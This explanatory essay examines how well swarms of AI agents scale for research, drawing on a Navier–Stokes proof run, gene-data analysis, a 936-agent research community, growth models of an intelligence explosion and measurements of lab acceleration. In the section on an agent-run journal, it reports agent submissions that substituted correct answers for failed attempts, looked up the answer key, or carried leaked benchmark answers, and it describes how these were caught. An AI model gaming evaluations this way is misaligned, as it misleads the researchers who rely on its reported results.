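The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them proved that a flow can also break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a fluid's motion. OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and included the Euler solution in the prompts. They also used Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each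 group and share them with the others. During the run, they switched the agents to a version of the model with more training.

The proof arrived on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. If the Euler group started at the same time, the work that built on its solution took at most about 38 hours. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, but not necessarily for the full 88 hours.

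The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so they did a great deal of work between messages. If 10,000 agents had produced all of this, each would have averaged about 270 messages and 13 million tokens. A million-token context window holds only a small fraction of that, so the agents would still have had to compact their histories or start afresh.

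Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. The actual cost could be quite different, because the agents ran an unreleased model and the calculation leaves out the tokens they read. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's Noam Brown called the process very expensive but said such costs tend to fall.

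After the agents had found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The formal check of the full proof came only at the end, so the agents, Codex and OpenAI's researchers had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing without it. They evidently did this well enough to reach a correct proof.

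OpenAI has not reported how smaller groups of agents did on Navier–Stokes. The closest comparison is the Euler result, which took a hundred agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. On Navier–Stokes, 10,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would be 880,000 agent-hours. Since the problems differ, the Euler result doesn't show whether a hundred agents could have solved Navier–Stokes. But a hundred agents running the new model were enough to settle an important open question, so the model itself probably explains much of the success. OpenAI had launched the effort partly because the model's performance had jumped.

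### The dispute over concurrent work

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were already studying how such equations break down. Scientific American reports that, with the help of Anthropic's models, they spent about a year developing an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Progress was slow until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down. They checked the proof in Lean.

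OpenAI started its run after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair were using a particular method on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before that work was public. It also says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

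The two Euler results also differ in that Buckmaster and Alpöge's flow has an external force acting on it, while the flow OpenAI's agents found does not. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to solve the version with a force. According to Axios, the dispute raises the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

Even on OpenAI's account, the swarm benefited from outside information. A rumour that someone has solved a famous problem makes it more reasonable to spend millions of dollars on such problems. People also decided which problem should get most of the agents. The 88 hours are therefore how long the swarm took with people directing it, after a hint that the goal was achievable. It is unknown how long the same agents would have taken if they had been spread evenly over all the problems.

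The human work isn't directly comparable either. Two people using language models took about a year to reach one Euler result, and nearly 100 agents took about two days to reach another, but the agents used a newer model and worked on a different version of the problem.

### Nearly 2,000 agents on brain-cell data

OpenAI, Scripps Research and the biotechnology company PerturbAI gave 1,946 agents running OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind model separate parts of a task that needs much less coordination. Scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes in mouse brains and measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. The agents compared these measurements with the scientific literature and suggested possible explanations for each effect in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026).

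One suggestion concerned Dctn1, a gene linked to a rare disease called Perry syndrome. Disrupting it was associated with more activity in genes that help make cholesterol, so the researchers proposed a possible link between cholesterol transport and nerve cell death. They have not yet tested this link in the laboratory.

This project compared many agents directly with one, unlike Cursor's SQLite experiment and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written which. Of their 60 judgements, 45 favoured the many-agent report, 10 favoured the single agent's and 5 were ties. On the largest workload, the many agents cited more than 700 sources and the single agent cited 11.

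This is decent evidence that experts preferred the many-agent system's reports. The 60 judgements cover only 20 pairs, so they are not all independent, but a lead of 45 to 10 is still large. However, the experts did not judge whether the biological explanations were true. Many references can make an untested explanation look more convincing even if it is wrong.

The comparison also changed more than the number of agents. A system that cites 700 sources has probably read much more than one that cites 11, and the extra reading might explain the preference. A fairer test would have one agent work through the genes in turn, with a fresh context for each. If all 1,946 agents worked for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 agent-hours, so one agent would need about 43 days to do the same work. Its reports might be equally good, in which case the swarm's advantage would be speed.

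OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the work as a way to find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in minutes instead of months. The months figure is an estimate, not a measurement, of how long a person would need to go through the results and papers one by one.

### A research community of 936 agents

The largest test of agents as independent researchers ran for twelve weeks. It is described in the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, led the team behind the preprint. The project grew from one laboratory to five, then to 35. People chose the research topics and provided hardware and money, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The 936 agents, about two-thirds of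 which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. Most studies were experiments on language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so another agent could check the results by running the code.

The agents were good at checking numbers. They kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. Agents audited the main findings by recalculating them from these files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The community gave failed hypotheses the same credit as successful ones, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

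A journal that one laboratory founded in the last week shows how much this depended on running or reading the code. Its agent referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. Referees that read only the text objected to 11 of 16 drafts with a known flaw, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrections openly mentioned the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost no evidence that a draft still had the flaw.

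When the journal's referees were unavailable, its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, and another looked up the answer key. After the editor posted a warning, an agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper. Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned a study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

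Agents were worse at interpreting correct numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed, although a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Agents once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Reviewing agents also shared the blind spots of the agents whose work they reviewed, because many ran on the same families of models.

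The agents fell short most clearly in coming up with new ideas. The most popular topic was continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on it with 166 papers by humans from major conferences.

| Share of papers on continual learning that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
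| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because conferences reject many papers and tend to favour new methods, whereas the agents' studies had passed no such filter. A second comparison used 202 agent studies and 202 human preprints from the same months, which had not needed a conference's approval. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored only 0.39 points lower than the preprints for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. They scored about 2 points higher for rigour and for not overstating their claims.

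The scores in the second comparison came from two Gemini models that read only the text. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judges failed a simple test with scrambled text, so the Gemini ratings deserve little weight. Neither comparison shows how large the gap in originality is, but the conference figures differ so much that selection alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The agents' papers received higher Gemini ratings than human preprints overall, but this lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored about the same as human preprints. This gives no sign that a larger community improves the average study, though the later laboratories also had different operators and procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

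The agents also built very little on one another's work. Random citing would have produced citation chains at least as long. The agents exchanged around 9,500 messages, or about ten each in twelve weeks, while the Navier–Stokes agents averaged perhaps 270 each in four days. The community resembled 936 mostly separate attempts more than one large team. More communication might not have helped, because in controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader and explored less.

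### Why one success says little about the number of agents

The Navier–Stokes run shows that a large swarm can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A single success doesn't show that a smaller swarm would have failed, or that the same swarm would usually succeed on similar problems.

Companies also choose which runs to announce. Suppose a company tries a large swarm on 20 open problems and has a 5% chance of solving each. It has a 64% chance of solving at least one. A swarm a hundredth of the size, with a 4% chance on each problem, would have a 56% chance. Someone who hears only about a success learns almost nothing about whether the extra agents were worth their cost.

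Lin reports that swarms running GPT-5.6 Sol went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced, and Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead. OpenAI's agents generated about 170 billion output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's September announcement reports a solution to only one of those problems, Euler. This is not a fair measure of failure, because the researchers moved agents away from the other Millennium problems partway through.

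To separate the effect of the number of agents from that of the model, an experiment could run one unchanged model on the same task with, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, several times at each size. Giving every size the same total number of tokens would show whether dividing the work helps, and giving every size the same amount of time would show what extra agents add when time is limited. Repeating the Navier–Stokes run in this way would be very expensive and would require a model that had never seen the published proof. A software project would be much cheaper. If each run cost $1,339, as Cursor's cheapest SQLite run did, five runs at each of the four sizes with equal token budgets would cost about $27,000.

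## What the curves imply for thousands of automated researchers

Economists already have a formula for how extra researchers affect the speed of progress. In a form that goes back to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, it is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, partly because some of them do the same work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", as Clark mentions. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

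For AI research, A can stand for how much a laboratory's algorithms get out of each chip. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A lets the laboratory run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which people call an intelligence explosion. If λ is less than β, progress slows down. The ratio λ/β corresponds to r in Forethought's model, where progress speeds up only if r exceeds 1.

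With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, r is 1.5, and each doubling of algorithm quality takes about 13% less time than the one before. With λ = 0.3 and the same β, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 7% longer.

We can estimate r from past data without knowing λ. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the formula implies that technology eventually grows r times as fast. Trammell mentions estimates that AI algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

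The historical estimates of r come from data on human researchers. If swarms had half the λ of human teams, r would be half as large too. Ord, who had hoped for a lower λ, estimated it at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms. Clark describes this as similar to what economists see in human teams, so the historical estimates would need little correction. The evidence is thin, however, because Ord's main example is a swarm of four agents, and nothing shows that its tasks resembled AI research.

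### A thousand agents on different curves

Small differences between curves matter a great deal when a laboratory can run thousands of agents. The table shows how many workers a group is equivalent to under five assumptions.

| Assumption | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss (λ = 1) | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| λ = 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 | 631 |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 100 |
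| Errors with a fixed correlation of 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| Longest chain of dependent steps is a fifth of the work | 5 at most | 5 at most | 5 at most |

The row for correlated errors gives the effective number of agents, which is a count of independent opinions, while the other rows measure speed. If the same ceiling of ten applied to speed, 1,000 agents would need about a year to finish a project that would take one worker ten years. Without that ceiling, they would need nearly four months at λ = 0.5 and about a month at λ = 0.7.

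λ = 0.7 and a correlation of 0.1 give almost the same answer for ten agents, but their answers differ by a factor of 13 for a thousand. Most controlled experiments have used fewer than 30 agents, and the two curves are hard to tell apart in that range.

### Different kinds of research follow different curves

Some research divides into separate items. When OpenAI, Scripps and PerturbAI studied 1,947 disrupted genes, a separate agent could work on each gene without waiting for the others. In work like this, λ could be close to 1 until there are as many agents as items, and after that extra agents add little.

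Proving a theorem or speeding up a program is more like a search for one success that a checker can confirm. The coverage curves apply here, so extra attempts keep helping, but by less and less. If the model's chance of success on a problem is practically zero, extra attempts are useless.

Tuning a model for a better score falls in between. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' Kaggle experiments, λ was about 0.53 for separate restarts and above 0.79 for four GPUs that shared their solutions. If 0.79 held for a thousand workers, they would be worth about 230. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs and gave no evidence of a gain beyond four.

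The curve for correlated errors is the most relevant to judgement, such as choosing a research direction or interpreting a result. Many agents in the community of 936 treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, and a thousand more agents prone to the same mistake would not correct one another.

A real project needs several of these kinds of work, and the slowest part can limit the overall speed. If agents speed up 90% of a project by a factor of 126 but the rest takes as long as before, the project finishes only about nine times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about how the company's researchers use agents, likewise predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

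### Why a benchmark curve is not a λ for research

A curve of benchmark scores against the number of agents mixes two effects. Agents may duplicate one another's work, and further improvements may be harder to find. Suppose one agent makes a program 4% faster in a day, while 16 agents make it 8% faster. The improvement has doubled, which looks like an exponent of 0.25. But if a single agent would need four days to reach 8%, then the 16 agents do the work of four, and λ is 0.5. Measuring λ therefore requires the single agent's results over longer periods as well as the team's.

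Even a correctly measured λ may not carry over to research. Benchmarks have a fixed goal and a score, but researchers must also decide which goals are worth pursuing. Each agent in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' experiment also had its own GPU, so more agents meant more experiments. In a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, additional agents would have to share them.

Experiments can cost much more than the agents that plan them. When METR (2026) had agents speed up the training of a small language model, experiments accounted for roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A thousand times as many agents would therefore need a much larger chip budget to run as many experiments each.

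The same problem could arise in other sciences. Clark quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who expect AI scientists to run short of physical resources and ways to test ideas before they run short of promising ones. The researchers propose a market to match ideas with scarce opportunities for experiments.

### Naam's case that agents add speed but little ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mostly solves problems faster and helps much less with solving harder ones. Naam compares experimental results with the curves in studies that predict an intelligence explosion, first for 100 agents and then for a billion, and finds far lower gains in the experiments. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems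 unless agents become much better at dividing up those problems.

The charts may overstate the gap, because Naam scales each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. On a benchmark where every tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of points, going from 10 agents to 100 adds one more unit even if the agents duplicate no work. The same step adds 3.2 units on a curve of research effort with λ = 0.5. If the experimental curves show benchmark scores, part of the gap comes from the scoring scale.

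Speed also matters more for research than Naam's distinction suggests. A laboratory that does ten years of research in one year will end that year with a better model, which may solve problems that the old one could not. In the growth formula, extra researchers increase the speed of research.

Naam's argument is stronger if progress depends on ideas that current models almost never have, however many agents are working. In that case, a faster search would only end sooner without finding anything. Naam considers it an open question whether groups of agents can make conceptual breakthroughs, and says there is less experimental data than one would like.

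Naam also has a more general objection, which does not depend on the number of agents. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. One reason for the estimate is that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. Naam calls the estimate tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

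If the strength in this estimate is the same quantity as r, the estimate puts r at only about 0.1 to 0.2, whereas the estimates that Trammell mentions imply values above 1. Most of that difference must come from how the estimates measure past progress and its growing difficulty, so a better estimate of λ for swarms would not resolve it.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

Trammell accepts that adding researchers has sped up progress in the past, but doubts that this can continue without limit. Duplicating a paper adds no value, unlike duplicating a factory, which doubles output. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and combine the results.

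Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI researchers couldn't avoid this kind of sequential work by running every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, too many to store, let alone test.

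At any moment, then, there is a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use. Trammell calls whatever raises the ceiling "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. Effective research effort is the smaller of the actual effort and the ceiling. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

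- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology itself advances, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, as before, and the ceiling rises in proportion to A^s while the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A. If s is 1 or more, the ceiling makes no difference and each doubling of algorithm quality takes 13% less time than the last. If s is 0.8, each doubling takes only about 5% less time. If s is two-thirds, every doubling takes equally long, and if s is lower, each doubling takes longer than the last. The historical value of r would be 1.5 in every case, so we can't use it to tell which case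 applies.

Trammell gives two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. First, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't make a run finish sooner than its slowest chain of steps allows. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

Coordination may be easier for AI than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling when AI takes over from human researchers. Cursor's SQLite experiment suggests that good design can also raise the ceiling, since the redesigned swarm wasted far less work with the same models.

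Copies of one model also share biases, which lowers the ceiling. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He predicts that further training should eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but in Hossain and colleagues' tests, training the same model twice with different random seeds barely increased the effective number of judges.

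The ceiling limits only what a laboratory gains from having more researchers. AI could also speed up research by making each researcher better at choosing experiments, which Trammell discusses as a separate effect. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if extra agents added very little.

### Patel's analogy with mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this will compress so much progress into one year that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

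The argument starts from mathematics, where models went from struggling with school contests in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without this ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models better. Persistently testing modest ideas could therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

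Patel supports this with the history of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, before the transformer paper appeared in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that was good at combining existing ideas might have done so.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker for checking results. Lean can check a proof cheaply, but METR notes that testing whether a new pretraining method works in a frontier model may take millions of dollars of training. Other improvements, such as cheaper ways to run a finished model, are easier to test, and small training runs can give early evidence about large ones. Patel's argument therefore probably applies sooner to the parts of AI research where results are easier to test.

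The 936-agent community also gives some reason for doubt. Its agents could test their ideas by running code, yet their studies on continual learning beat the strongest existing method far less often than human conference papers did. The comparison was biased in favour of the human papers, so it does not rule out what Patel expects from stronger systems.

### Evidence from inside the laboratories

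If AI labour is already speeding up research, companies that use a lot of it should be improving their models faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff examined this by working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees, and reviewing data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It put the speed-up at a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8).

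*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

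Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The assessment counts against the view that AI has yet to speed up AI research, and so gives Patel some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also emphasises that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.)

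But a doubling of speed is too small to show which curve applies to thousands of agents. Doubling the speed would take four times the research labour if λ is 0.5, 2.7 times if λ is 0.7, and only 2.25 times on the curve that levels off at a tenfold speed-up. The doubling could also come from better agents rather than more of them.

OpenAI's data suggest a larger change over a shorter time. The company measured how well 13 of its base models predicted text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

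AI researchers may not have caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. At the old rate, two years of progress would account for a fall of only about 0.044. Most of the change would have to come from larger training runs, or from research that had moved faster than the released models showed. Both are plausible, and gw presents this as the leading explanation, not an established one.

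### 124 times the tokens and 1.6 times the experiments

Naam cites figures from OpenAI as a sign of steep diminishing returns. The average researcher's token use grew 124-fold, but experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Since 1.6 is about 124^0.1, someone might conclude that λ is 0.1, which would mean a thousand agents do the work of only two.

Neither number appears in the text of OpenAI's post, so they presumably come from its charts. In the text, OpenAI says that in August 2026 experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It adds that its computing power also grew significantly over this period, so agents may not have caused the whole increase.

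The growth in tokens also overstates the growth in research labour, because agents started from a very low level. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If agent time grew 124-fold, it started at 0.025 days per human day, and the total of human and agent work rose from 1.025 to 4.1 days, a factor of four. On this rough calculation, the exponent is 0.34, and a thousand agents would be worth about ten workers.

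Even 0.34 is not a λ for research, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, and experiments are only a step towards progress. The number of experiments would understate the agents' value if they helped people choose better experiments without running many more, and would overstate it if they made it easy to run pointless ones.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a shortage of chips was limiting the number of experiments. Security restrictions cut the computing allocated to its newest class of model, Astra, by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly increased their use of computing on other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction. They evidently had other experiments ready to run, so adding more agents would partly have increased the number of experiments waiting for chips.

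People are a limit too. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents spent only a tiny share of their tokens on high-level planning. Researchers also differed greatly in how much they used agents. The median researcher used just over $600 of tokens a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) interprets this as a sign that a few people are comfortable running many agents while most use them sparingly. OpenAI's figures therefore describe people with AI assistants more than a population of independent AI researchers.

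### Giving one research problem to more and more agents

Trammell proposes an experiment that would measure the limits directly. Researchers would give increasingly large populations of agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, then measure how much progress each population makes. They could see at what size extra agents start to duplicate work or slow one another down. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how far that point moves, which is how Trammell's three cases differ.

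Trammell suggests NanoGPT training as the problem, where people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The record gets harder to beat as it falls, so the experiment would also have to separate this effect from the efficiency lost by working in parallel. Comparing each population with one agent that works for longer would separate the two.

METR has run agents on this problem, but varied the agents' spending rather than their number. Its six runs started from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. To compare agents with people, METR asked two frequent contributors how long an improvement takes. Their answers work out to about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

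METR then looked for the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents do better than people below this budget and worse above it. After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated this budget at between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. At $3,000, both would have cut training time by about 1.2%. At $10,000, people would have cut it by about 4%, and agents by less.

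GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on the record, but the gains disappeared when METR retested the final versions of their work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's organisers would have accepted only about 70% of their changes. The agents probably ran experiments inefficiently, but METR expects a better setup would reduce the cost without raising the largest improvement they could reach.

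METR explains why running an agent twice does not double the gain by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples easily, but a second agent of the same height finds them already gone. A taller agent, or a person, can still pick more. If the comparison holds for NanoGPT, a thousand copies of the same agent would soon run out of improvements they could find, and a better model would help more than adding copies.

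The runs don't show how many copies it would take to reach that point. Hambardzumyan and colleagues varied the number of workers, but only up to eight and only on Kaggle competitions. Trammell's experiment would need much larger populations, each with enough computing to test its ideas.
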